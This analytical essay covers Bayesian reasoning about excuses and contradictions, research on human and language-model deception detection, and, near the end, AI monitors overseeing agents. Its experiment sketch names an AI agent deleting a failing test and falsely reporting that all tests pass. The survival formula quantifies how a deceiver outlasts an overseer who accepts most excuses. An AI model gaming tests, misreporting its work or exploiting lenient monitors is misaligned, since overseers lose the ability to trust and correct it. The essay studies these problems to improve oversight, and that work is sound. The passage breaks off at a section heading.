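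Kassin and colleagues tested that possibility by telling a new set of participants that exactly half the confessions were false. The investigators' bias toward believing confessions disappeared, as Street's theory of informed guessing would predict for people who had been relying on a mistaken expectation. But they were no better than the earlier group at telling true confessions from false ones, and just as confident.

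## When should an excuse be believed?

The investigators who knew how many of the confessions were false still couldn't tell which ones. Someone judging an excuse needs to know both how common deception is and how well the evidence separates liars from honest people. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. Applying it to the colleague and her missing figures requires several numbers that nobody has measured, so the numbers used here for the office example are all invented.

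### What a contradiction is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose that before the client writes, there is a 1% chance that the colleague is deceiving the office. The odds of deception are then 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if she is deceiving, divided by its probability if she is honest. Suppose a contradiction is found in 40% of deceptive cases and 8% of honest ones. The ratio is 40 ÷ 8 = 5, so the odds of deception rise to 5 to 99, which is a chance of 5 in 104, or about 4.8%.

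Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 statements like hers, 100 are deceptive, and 40 of those involve a contradiction. The other 9,900 are honest, and 792 of those involve a contradiction. So about 19 in 20 statements that involve a contradiction are honest.

Much stronger evidence can still leave a person probably innocent. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary crime on an island of 10,000 people, any of whom could have left a DNA trace, and a test that matches the wrong person one time in 1,000. A match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but the chance that the matching person left the trace is only about 9%, because about ten other islanders would match too. But a detective who knows that half of his suspects are lying starts from odds of 1 to 1. The contradiction that raised the probability of lying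 to 4.8% for the colleague would raise it to 83% for one of his suspects.

The ratio of 5 can vary, as can the starting odds. According to *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, earlier studies found liars as consistent as truth-tellers across repeated interviews, presumably because the liars took care to repeat themselves. A contradiction between interviews would then have a ratio of about 1 and wouldn't help distinguish liars from truth-tellers. The interviewers in the new study asked focused questions, some about minor details, pressed for quick answers and didn't reveal that another interview would follow. Under those conditions, the liars were less consistent than the truth-tellers.

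The ratio also shrinks if honest people often contradict themselves. Olson and Charman's students had to correct 36% of their truthful alibis. If honest speakers run into contradictions 36% of the time and deceivers 40%, a contradiction raises the chance of deception only from 1% to 1.1%. Many people seem not to allow for this. *Beliefs about suspect alibis* surveyed 343 people in Britain, Israel and Sweden, who tended not to believe that innocent suspects' alibis might include accidental errors. In the same example, someone who thinks that honest speakers run into contradictions only 1% of the time would put the chance of deception after a contradiction at 29%.

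Adding or leaving out a detail hardly makes a story contradictory. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Details that appeared only in the second account were 87% accurate, and those that appeared only in the first were 93% accurate. Conflicting details, of which at least one must be wrong, were rare and only 49% accurate. A speaker who adds something she hadn't mentioned before is therefore probably remembering it.

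### An excuse that anyone could give

The colleague now says that the mail server must have held the file back. Suppose that honest people in her position can offer a plausible excuse 90% of the time and deceivers 60%. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 90, or two-thirds, so the chance of deception falls from 4.8% to about 3.3%. The excuse counts slightly in her favor because deceivers are less likely to have one. If she had offered no plausible excuse, the chance would have risen to about 17%.

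But anyone can blame a mail server. If deceivers can offer such an excuse as often as honest people, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 4.8%. The ratio is also 1 for anything said by a speaker with no credibility, as in Fenton and colleagues' model of witness statements. A skilled deceiver chooses her excuse to fit the facts, so an unchecked excuse from her should change nobody's mind, however well it fits.

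With a 4.8% chance of deception, though, the colleague is still very probably honest. People in the office were right to keep thinking so, but her excuse gave them no additional reason to. This is easy to miss because a listener who was right to believe the speaker tends to think the explanation was good. The mistake becomes apparent only where deception is common. In the detective's case, a listener who accepts an empty excuse is ignoring an 83% chance of deception.

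An unchecked excuse can even count against the person who gives it. In *It wasn't me, check the cameras!* (2023), participants imagined that the police suspected them of a minor crime and chose a response. Those who imagined being guilty were more likely than the innocent to choose a response that seemed checkable but wasn't over one that plainly couldn't be checked. A second experiment found that such responses made observers think a suspect more innocent, when they should have had the opposite effect, at least given the choices in the first experiment. An excuse that invites a check hasn't passed one, and a liar risks little by offering it if nobody checks.

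### What a check adds

Suppose someone checks the server. An honest excuse passes the check 85% of the time and a false one 10%. The table starts from two base rates, and its last two rows assume an excuse that deceivers could offer as easily as anyone else.

| Stage | If 1% are deceiving | If 50% are deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contradiction | 1% | 50% |
| After the contradiction | 4.8% | 83% |
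| After an unchecked excuse that honest people find easier to give | 3.3% | 77% |
| After an unchecked excuse that anyone could give | 4.8% | 83% |
| After that excuse passes a check | 0.6% | 37% |
| After that excuse fails a check | 23% | 97% |

Checking an excuse tells us far more about whether the speaker is honest than hearing it does, but the result can still mislead. If half the speakers are deceiving, one who passes the check still has a 37% chance of being a deceiver. Most people who fail it are honest when deception is rare. The log may be incomplete, or the colleague may have been wrong about the server because she was guessing too. A mistaken guess about why a file went missing is not evidence that she lied about sending it, so a failed check in an office like hers is a reason to look further, but not yet to accuse her.

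Whether to check an excuse depends on what is at stake. If believing a false excuse would cost the firm £10,000, a 4.8% chance of deception means an expected loss of about £480, which easily justifies spending ten minutes checking a server log. If it would cost £20, the expected loss is about £1, and the office might as well not check.

These figures assume that honest people can produce proof. In an office they often can, because computers keep logs, but proof of an alibi is less common. Heath, Stein and Afiouni (2021), in *But I Wasn't There!*, studied 377 wrongly convicted people who were later cleared by DNA evidence. Of these, 65% had an alibi, but only about 10% presented physical evidence for it, and many relied on friends or family. Olson and Wells found much the same when they asked people to produce alibis. According to Blue Line, 9% of these alibis had strong physical evidence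 and 6% had a witness with no motive to help.

Suppose 9% of honest people can produce proof and 1% of liars can fake it. Producing proof makes deception much less likely, but failing to produce it raises the chance of deception only from 4.8% to 5.2%. People who treat missing proof as strong evidence of deception have usually not considered how many honest people could produce it.

A check also loses value if the speaker can influence it. If friends vouched for liars often enough that false excuses passed 25% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that a speaker whose excuse passed was lying would be about 1.5%, higher than before the contradiction arose. Mock jurors in *The effect of evidence timing and witness motivation upon juror evaluations* made some allowance for this. They found prompt alibi evidence more reliable when the witness had no relationship with the defendant. For corroboration,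 the office should therefore prefer the server log to a friend who remembers seeing the colleague press "send".

### Explaining away

The client's inbox could be empty because the colleague never sent the file or because the server stopped it. The empty inbox makes both causes more likely, and learning that one occurred then makes the other less likely. This pattern of inference is called explaining away.

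Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, illustrate explaining away with mosquito bites. Several mosquito species on an island can transmit the same fever, so a patient with the fever has probably had an infected bite from at least one of them. If a test shows a bite from one species, a bite from another becomes less likely. If the first bite would have caused the fever for certain, the chance of the second falls back to what it was before the patient fell ill.

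Confirming that an excuse could explain the contradiction only returns the chance of deception to its starting point of 1%. Suppose the log shows that the server was blocking every large attachment on Friday. The client would then have received nothing whether or not the colleague had sent the file, so the empty inbox is no evidence either way, and the chance returns to 1%. If the log shows her own file in the queue, she did send it, and the chance of this particular deception falls to almost nothing. In the table, passing a check takes the chance below 1% because some checks find this more direct evidence.

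Explaining away also depends on the causes being independent. If the colleague knew that the server was failing on Friday, she might have picked that day to claim she had sent something. Outages would then accompany false claims more often than true ones, so finding an outage would be less reassuring. Cruz and colleagues point out that a strong enough link between two causes can reverse the inference, so that finding one cause makes the other more likely.

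### Counting an innocent explanation twice

Honest people run into contradictions 8% of the time because of innocent problems such as a server fault, a wrong address or two mixed-up files. If these never happened, the figure would be close to zero and a contradiction would be nearly conclusive. A listener who has used the 8% figure has therefore already allowed for them. If she then lowers her estimate again because the server might have been at fault, she counts the same fact twice and can return to 1% without learning anything.

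Learning about an unfamiliar cause, however, can justify changing the honest rate. A newcomer who didn't know that mail servers hold back large files may have set the rate too low. If she doubles it to 16%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.5 and the chance of deception to about 2.5%. Because the new rate already includes this cause, she shouldn't lower the chance of deception again when somebody next mentions the server.

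People don't make these inferences very reliably. In the mosquito experiment, 37 participants had to say whether evidence of one bite made another more likely, less likely or neither. When "less likely" was the correct answer because of explaining away, they chose it no more often than chance. The correct change averaged less than four percentage points when the patient definitely had the fever, so they may have thought it too small to report. In another experiment, *Explaining away*, participants also explained away too little, though they largely accepted the starting probabilities they were given.

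Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, found the opposite error in a more emotive case. It was adapted from a real case in England, in which a couple accused of harming their baby were exonerated because the child had a rare blood disorder. Participants read that, of children admitted with the same bleeding, 1 in 100 had been abused by their parents and 1 in 1,000 had the disorder. Most ignored these rates. In the first experiment, starting estimates averaged 53% for abuse and 27% for the disorder. When the child then tested positive for the disorder, participants correctly lowered their estimates of abuse, but by too much.

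Shengelia and Lagnado attribute this to zero-sum thinking, in which people treat any support for one cause as evidence against the other. A child can have the disorder and also suffer abuse, but reminding participants of this in the second experiment didn't stop the error. In an office, someone making the same error would hear that the server failed on Friday and conclude that a colleague must have sent the file.

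### A contradiction in a murder case

Fenton and colleagues analyzed a real case, the killing of a Dutch woman who had been out with her husband near the village of Simonshaven. The trial court convicted the husband, who blamed a man in the bushes. Fenton and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram of possible causes and evidence in which every link has a probability, and entered the evidence step by step.

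Other evidence had already raised the probability of guilt to 93% before the contradiction was entered into the network. A witness had seen the couple making love on the car at a time when the husband said they were walking, and this raised the probability to 96%. In the network, the probability that he was credible was also under 1%, so his word alone could hardly help him. But evidence that the police had failed to secure the scene lowered the probability of guilt to 80%, and evidence pointing to a man suspected of similar killings lowered it to 46%. That man didn't fit the husband's description of the man in the bushes, however, and this second contradiction raised the probability of guilt back to 74%.

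Most of the probabilities were the modellers' own judgements, made in about 24 hours of work, so the percentages can't be used to judge whether the husband did it. The order of events is more useful. His excuse mattered only once other evidence supported it, and whether it held up then depended on a detail he had supplied himself.

The contradiction was also weaker than it first seemed. The couple could have made love and gone for a walk at different times. A visit to the scene during the appeal showed that it would have been hard to see people in a car from where the witness had stood, let alone what they were doing. A good excuse can reasonably make a listener doubt the evidence against it. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio*, gave participants strong DNA evidence against a suspect along with alibis of varying strength. The stronger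 the alibi, the less guilty they thought he was and the more they suspected an error in the DNA evidence. They were right to consider an error, because the reported ratio leaves out the chance that someone mislabelled a sample.

### Surviving fifty contradictions

Someone who deceives for months will run into many contradictions. Let q be the probability that an overseer notices any one of them, and a the probability that the overseer accepts the excuse for it. A contradiction ends the deception only if the overseer notices it and rejects the excuse, which has a probability of q(1 − a). If each contradiction is independent of the others, the chance of surviving n of them is:

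(1 − q(1 − a))^n

With q = 0.3 and n = 50, the results are:

| Share of excuses the overseer accepts | Deceiver's chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 99% | 86% |

An overseer who accepts four excuses out of five nearly always catches the deceiver in the end, even though accepting that many seems gullible, while one who accepts 99 out of 100 hardly ever does. Small differences in the acceptance rate matter when the rate is high, because an overseer who accepts 95% of excuses rejects five times as many as one who accepts 99%. Noticing more contradictions could help just as much, because doubling q has the same effect as doubling the share of excuses rejected.

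Rejecting more excuses also hurts honest people. Suppose an honest worker runs into a fifth as many contradictions, or ten over the same period. An overseer who accepts 80% of everyone's excuses has a 46% chance of wrongly condemning that worker. If the overseer accepts 95%, the chance is still 14%. Without a way to tell true excuses from false ones, a stricter overseer accepts fewer false excuses but rejects more true ones.

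### Overseers who keep count

The formula treats the fiftieth contradiction like the first, leaving out the evidence from the previous 49. Suppose instead that the overseer remembers earlier contradictions, each contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 5, and every excuse is one that anyone could give. The chance of deception then rises from 1% to 4.8% after one contradiction, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. Four co-workers who each heard one of the four excuses would each put the chance at 4.8%, but if they compared notes they would put it at 86%.

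They would also have to remember the statements that ran into no contradiction. Each of these has a ratio of 60 ÷ 92, or about 0.65, so it counts slightly in the speaker's favour. Three contradictions in three statements give a 56% chance of deception, but three in ten statements give only 6%. An office that records only complaints will end up suspecting its longest-serving staff, because they have had the most time to accumulate them.

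Suppose an overseer accepts every excuse but opens an investigation at the tenth contradiction she notices. If she notices 30% of them, she has a 96% chance of noticing ten by the deceiver's fiftieth contradiction. An honest worker with ten contradictions would be investigated only if the overseer noticed all ten, which would happen about six times in a million. On these numbers, this overseer catches slightly more deceivers than the one who rejected one excuse in five and kept no count, and she spares nearly all the honest people whom that overseer would condemn.

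Real honest workers vary much more than this. One may have a badly configured mail program that loses a file every week. Her contradictions share one innocent cause, so ten of them are little more evidence than one, and multiplying by 5 each time would be a serious mistake. Pooled records have the same weakness if three people report the same incident. An overseer can usually find out whether a shared cause is real by checking it once, and that check is more useful the more incidents the excuse is supposed to cover. A deceiver who blames the server every time therefore takes a bigger risk than one who varies the story, though the varied story should look less likely with each unrelated accident.

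It isn't clear that people use records this way even when they have them. In *Consistency and credibility in legal reasoning*, participants who read a realistic trial transcript changed their judgements of guilt and credibility when testimony was inconsistent, but not when the defendant had previous convictions. People might, however, take more notice of a string of recent excuses than of an old conviction.

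### What one excuse does to the next

An excuse is a new claim, so it can create a new contradiction. According to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, this often happens when interviewers hold back what they know. For example, a liar who realises partway through the interview that cameras may have filmed him admits to having been in the shopping mall, but not in the shop that was robbed. This conflicts with his earlier statement, and liars produce more such inconsistencies than truth-tellers do.

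New contradictions do little to help an overseer who accepts excuses for them too. If every accepted excuse creates exactly one further contradiction, the deceiver's chance of surviving the original fifty falls only from 86% to 81% when the overseer accepts 99% of excuses. It falls from 5% to under 2% when the overseer accepts 80%.

A partial admission does, or should do, more lasting damage, because it casts doubt on everything else the speaker has said. In the network for the Dutch case, a credible speaker's statement has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of what he says, and the statement of a speaker who isn't credible has a ratio of 1. Suppose that such a speaker makes a given claim half the time, whether or not it is true. If there is a 90% chance that the colleague is credible, her word multiplies the odds of what she says by about 16, compared with about 3 at 50% and only 1.2 at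 10%. If she admits that she lied about Friday because she was at a hospital, her co-workers may well forgive her, but they should also recheck anything they accepted on her word alone.

Even without an admission from the deceiver, a very trusting overseer can protect herself by becoming slightly less willing to accept each new excuse. In the example with fifty contradictions, she notices fifteen on average. If she always has a 99% chance of accepting each excuse, the deceiver has an 86% chance of getting through all fifteen. If she starts at 99% but drops by three percentage points after each excuse, his chance is about 2%.

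An overseer could also become more accepting of a person's excuses over repeated incidents. Truth-default theory predicts that suspicion fades between incidents, and a person who has already explained several problems may get a reputation for having good explanations. If all anyone did in the earlier incidents was ask the person, an overseer who thinks "we've looked into her before and it was always fine" is making the same mistake as Madoff's investors.

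## Do language models presume that statements are honest?

How a language model overseer treats excuses will depend partly on how readily it labels people honest. Researchers have measured this mainly by giving models statements already used to test human judges. Here, a model "believes" a statement only in the sense that it labels the statement honest. The tendency to believe varies so much with the model, the kind of statement and the wording of the question that each result describes only the models named, some of which are already old.

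### Early models believed almost everything

Markowitz and Hancock (2024) made the first comparison of how often people and language models judge statements to be honest, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*. They collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements to be honest, depending on the instructions, compared with 67% to 99% for the models.

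They also looked for the truth-default in the strict sense. When nobody asked GPT-4 about honesty, it did not mention the possibility of deception. This is the nearest equivalent of Clare's experiments, but it is weaker evidence. Clare asked people to report whatever they had been thinking, whereas a chatbot usually answers only the question it is given, so we can't infer much from what it doesn't mention.

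In *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), the early models called an average of 99% of statements honest when asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The figure was 97% when the instructions said that the text might be deceptive. When the instructions said that exactly half the statements were lies, it fell to 67%, and average accuracy rose from 51% to 61%.

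That looks like an improvement in lie detection, but it may not be one. A judge who calls 99% of an even mix honest will score about 50%, however well it can tell truths from lies. Psychologists therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates discrimination from the general lean:

d′ = z(share of truths believed) − z(share of lies believed)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who believes lies as often as truths has a d′ of 0, and the average person in Bond and DePaulo's review scores about 0.2. The early models' averages give a d′ of roughly 0.5 under the neutral instructions and 0.6 when the models were told that half the statements were lies. Being told the base rate made the models far more likely to call a statement a lie but hardly improved their ability to distinguish lies from truths.

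### Do models that reason believe less?

Barkett and colleagues tested whether newer models also tend to presume honesty. They were particularly interested in "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Eight models each judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three sets of instructions, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The main comparison was between three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1) and three other models from the same companies (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and V3).

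On average, the reasoning models labeled 59% of the reviews honest, and the other models labeled 71% honest. The widest gap between models from the same company came when the instructions mentioned that the text might be deceptive. With those instructions, o3 labeled 49.5% of the reviews honest and GPT-4.1 labeled 93% honest.

According to the paper's abstract, the reasoning models were less truth-biased than the others but still more so than people. The figures support only part of that:

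| Instructions | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64% | 72% | 78% |
| Mention possible deception | no figure | 49% | 71% |
| State that half are lies | 59% | 57% | 64% |

The reasoning models exceeded people only under the neutral instructions. Their overall average is at the bottom of the human range, and rises to 67% if we add o4-mini, a reasoning model that Barkett and colleagues tested but left out of the main comparison. The human figures come from Markowitz and Hancock, whose participants judged other kinds of statement as well as hotel reviews, so a difference of a few points means little.

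It is also unclear whether reasoning is what reduced the bias, because the evidence comes from only three pairs of models that differ in many other respects. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning steps interrupt a tendency to believe, much as reflection might in a person. But R1 called 79% of the reviews honest across the three sets of instructions, while V3, which does not reason in this way, called only 55% honest.

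The gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 is also less impressive than it looks. Under the neutral instructions o3 was right 67% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.5%, yet they had a d′ of about 0.9 and 1.0. GPT-4.1 apparently distinguished real reviews from fake ones about as well as o3 did, and simply demanded much more before it would call one fake. (It doubted only one of the 100 real reviews. If it had doubted two, its d′ would have been about 0.8, so the comparison is rough.)

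A small change in the instructions greatly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments. Under the neutral instructions, it called 66.5% of the reviews honest and was right 69.5% of the time. When the instructions mentioned deception, it called only 29% honest, a strong lie-bias, and its accuracy fell to 59.5%. It caught many more of the fake reviews, but the share of real reviews it doubted rose from 14% to 61%.

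Barkett and colleagues couldn't get the original GPT-3.5, so they tested its successor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under the neutral instructions, it classified 53% of the reviews as honest, far below the 99% average that Markowitz and Hancock had found for their three models. The successor may differ from the original, or the earlier result may have depended on the mix of statements.

### Friends and suspects

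A language model's lean toward judging statements honest can reverse when it judges an interrogation, which gives much more reason for suspicion than a hotel review does. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Some of the people talked about friends, truthfully or not, and others answered questions about cheating in Levine's trivia game.

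Gemini called 71.7% of the statements about friends honest and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. With the interrogations, it called more than three-quarters of the interviewees liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Michigan State University, reports that the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies in one study but only 19.5% of the truths. This tendency to call people liars makes accuracy very low when most people are honest. In one set of interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, Gemini's accuracy was 15.9% when the sample contained a realistic share of liars.

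The more than 19,000 "AI participants" in the studies were all the same model playing different characters. Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias, which is a little surprising given how strongly other instructions affect these models.

When a model believes friends and disbelieves suspects, its behaviour looks more like the informed guess in Street's theory, based on what such speakers are generally like. It does not have a default in Levine's sense. Levine could reply that an accusation of cheating is a trigger. That would explain why belief fell, but people usually still lean towards belief after experimenters warn them, whereas Gemini leaned heavily towards disbelief.

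### Seven theories of lying

If a model's lean is so easy to shift, a good theory of deception might shift it in a useful direction. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. They took 700 statements from five earlier collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, testimony from real trials and two sets of interviews from the trivia game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged each statement under instructions based on each of seven theories. For half of the 39,200 judgements, the model also received the six passages from the theory's literature that best matched the statement.

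When possible, Markowitz and Levine asked the people who developed each theory to choose its literature. One of the seven theories was Levine's own truth-default theory, so Levine did not help build the systems or analyse the results.

The passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. They lowered the share of statements called honest only slightly, from 59.7% to 57.0%. The choice of theory affected that share far more. It was 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check, and 88.1% with truth-default theory.

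Even in the runs without passages, the instructions summarised the theory's principles, so the study doesn't show how these models would have judged statements without any theory. It does suggest that a summary is enough to determine whether the models tend to judge statements honest or dishonest. With truth-default theory, they called 88.2% of statements honest without the passages and 88.0% with them.

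On average, the models called 58.3% of the statements honest. This is not a truth-bias, because 59% of the statements were honest. A program that called every statement honest would have been right 59% of the time, slightly more often than the models were even with the best of the theories.

Accuracy did vary somewhat between theories, from 51% to 59%, and truth-default theory came second. These figures are hard to interpret, because a credulous judge scores well when most people are honest. The hotel reviews allow a fairer comparison because exactly half were fake. The table gives results for four of the theories, without the extra passages, with d′ calculated from the published figures:

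| Theory in the instructions | Reviews called honest | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications (honest accounts are richer) | 50% | 71% | 1.1 |
| Verifiability approach | 57% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Ekman's leakage approach (liars betray their emotions) | 83% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Truth-default theory | 98% | 52% | 1.0 |

The models could tell real reviews from fake ones about equally well whichever theory they were given, but some theories made them call nearly everything honest. Judged by accuracy, the first two theories seem to have helped the models and truth-default theory seems to have made them useless, although their d′ values are almost the same. The other three theories fall in much the same range, from 0.9 to 1.3. The d′ calculation pools four models that differ in how readily they call a review honest, so the second digit means little.

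The models called 91% of opinions about friends honest when using truth-default theory and 41% when using details and complications, but d′ was about 0.1 with both, so they couldn't tell who was lying. Testimony from trials is a partial exception. Its d′ ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the theories, though some of that could be noise because the sample had only 61 lies.

The trivia-game interviews show that high accuracy can be misleading. In the larger set, 94 of 112 interviewees were honest. When told to use Ekman's theory, the models believed a quarter of them and were right 33% of the time. When told to use truth-default theory, they believed 84% and were right 74% of the time. But d′, which measures how well the models distinguished honest interviewees from liars, was close to zero with both theories, so accuracy rose with truth-default theory only because most of the sample was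 honest.

Markowitz and Levine similarly conclude from the averages that a theory gave the models a rule for answering when a statement was uninformative, but no new information about the statement. Telling a credulous model to be suspicious would probably also give it only a rule for answering, at least for statements like these. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most truth-biased.

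### True statements from liars

Some of these failures may come from confusing honesty with accuracy. A person can say something true while believing it is false. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built a test around this difference. They asked people, in German and English, to argue for a claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report what they believed. They counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the claim was correct.

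Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 14B and GPT-4o-mini all labelled most of these arguments honest when given simple instructions, even though the instructions stated that the writer's intention mattered more than the facts. Mistral labelled one argument honest that camel humps hold fat and another that they hold water, and its explanation both times was that the information was accurate. When it wrongly labelled an honest writer dishonest, its explanation often cited a factual error or, in one collection of statements, a contradiction. A model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its answer, but these fit Mistral's mistakes.

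Velutharambath and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step before answering. The smaller models became more likely to call things lies. One of them seemed to do very well, but only because it called every argument a lie in a collection that was mostly deceptive. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B again leaned towards belief under every kind of instruction. More reasoning therefore went with less belief only in the small models, which adds to the doubts about Barkett and colleagues' explanation. No change in wording or model size raised performance on the arguments much above chance. The pattern was nearly the same in both languages.

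Examples helped more than instructions did, but only with some material. On two other collections, performance clearly improved when the model first saw labelled statements similar to the one it had to judge. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the models were picking up quirks of each collection.

The hotel reviews have a well-known quirk of this kind. Their compilers copied the real ones from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fakes, so a program can succeed by recognising where a text came from. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) point this out in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, and note that about a quarter of the research reports they examined had used those reviews. The d′ of about 1 that models achieve on them therefore probably overstates how well they detect deception.

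Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 lie-detection programs from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. That is much better than people do unaided, but most of these programs had learned from labelled examples, often from the same collection later used to test them. Accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points when they were tested on a different collection. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simpler statistical methods, perhaps because researchers had mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. The review covers work found by March 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

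### Why would a model lean towards belief?

Markowitz and Hancock suggested that models pick up the tendency to presume honesty from the human writing they are trained on. That is plausible, since people mostly write as though others are honest. Testing it properly would mean training similar models on different text and comparing them, which none of these studies did. Their explanation would also have to account for Gemini's disbelief of suspects, and it might, since human writing also contains plenty of lying suspects.

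Barkett and colleagues suggest that agreeableness causes the truth-bias. Developers adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so models can become sycophantic, flattering users and going along with their mistakes. Barkett and colleagues cite GPT-4.1 as evidence, because it correctly judged about 98% of the honest reviews and only 16% of the fakes. But a strong truth-bias would produce that pattern whatever its cause. It is also unclear why an agreeable model should side with the reviewer, since a user who asks whether a review is fake hasn't claimed that it is real.

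Agreeableness could be why particular models accept statements as honest, but it can't be a general explanation, because models don't consistently tend to say yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency. Their answers depended heavily on wording. When classifying contract clauses by whether they capped liability, Llama 3.3 70B answered positively in 95% of cases under neutral instructions and in 56% when asked for a yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

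Pressure from a user makes models give way. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), the small model Ministral 3 8B accepted 4% of mistaken corrections and 33% of sound ones when the user put them neutrally. When the user persisted, it accepted 69% of the mistaken ones and 91% of the sound ones. Again, the model became much more willing to accept corrections but no better at telling sound ones from mistaken ones. However, the experiment concerns whether a user is right, not whether someone is lying.

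Of these studies, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examines causes most closely and uses the newest models, but it also addresses a slightly different question, how models judge motives. Wu and Shi asked why a doctor had reported a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) all rated the doctor as less selfish and less eager to harm the colleague than people did.

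In a related test, people and Gemma explained in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 1% or fewer of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish. A sentence of the same length about moving an armchair had little effect. This closely resembles Levine's idea of a trigger, since Gemma hardly ever mentioned malice until the story gave a reason for it.

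Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activity, using simple detectors they had trained to recognise each motive. If later training had taught the model to understate malice in its ratings, the detectors should have found more malice than the ratings showed. They found no such difference. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signal, so the model did overstate the doctor's good motives in its answers. These results are evidence against the idea that Gemma's ratings concealed an internal suspicion of the doctor, but they don't show whether the weak malice signal comes from the original training text or from the later training. Comparing the same model before and after the later training would help.

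Gemma's answers were not charitable to everyone. When the insurance employee kept quiet, all of them mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's answers. A model that attributes good motives to whistleblowers may still attribute bad ones to other people, and judging a motive is different from judging whether a statement is a lie. Tests of how models this recent judge honesty would be more useful than further arguments about GPT-4.

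### A statement is not a record

Almost all of these experiments gave a model a short text or recording from a stranger and nothing to check it against. Markowitz and Levine acknowledge that this rules out evidence and confessions, the two best ways to detect a lie. If the colleague's message on Monday had been one of the 700 statements, the models would have seen "I sent the figures on Friday" without the client's reply or the server's log, so they could not have worked out whether it was true, whatever theory of lying they used.

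Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, faced the same difficulty when they built a test from films and from recordings of a party game in which some players must lie about their roles. To decide whether a speaker was withholding something, evading a question or making something up, they needed the whole recording and an independent source such as the script or the players' secret roles. They gave the models only a clip of at most 12 seconds. They accept that some clips can't be resolved, because the same few seconds could come from an honest conversation or a deceptive one.

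A monitor usually has an AI agent's record as well as its statements, so it can compare what the agent reported with what it did. Poor accuracy on isolated statements therefore doesn't show that a model would be a poor monitor. Lies told by models may also be easier to detect than lies told by people. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that four methods of detecting models' lies worked better in more capable models, across 31 models, though not well enough for confident conclusions.

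But a fuller record can also include a contradiction and the speaker's excuse for it, and none of these experiments showed a model both. A model that doubts a suspect's bare denial might still accept a good explanation, and one that believes every hotel reviewer might reject a report that contradicts a log.

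## Do AI monitors excuse the actions of AI agents?

An experiment to answer this would be easy to design. Researchers would collect records in which an AI agent's report contradicts its actions, such as when an agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass. Some agents would give a true explanation for the contradiction and others a false one. A monitor would judge each record with and without the explanation, and the researchers would measure whether explanations made it more lenient and whether true ones did so more than false ones.

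Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest published experiment compares a monitor's verdicts with and without the agent's reasoning, but the agent wrote that reasoning before anyone had objected. One company's account of its monitor's mistakes in daily use is also fairly direct evidence, though it covers few cases. Other evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from models judging their own work, a game in which players accuse each other, and teams of agents that leave problems for someone else.

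### Reading the agent's reasons

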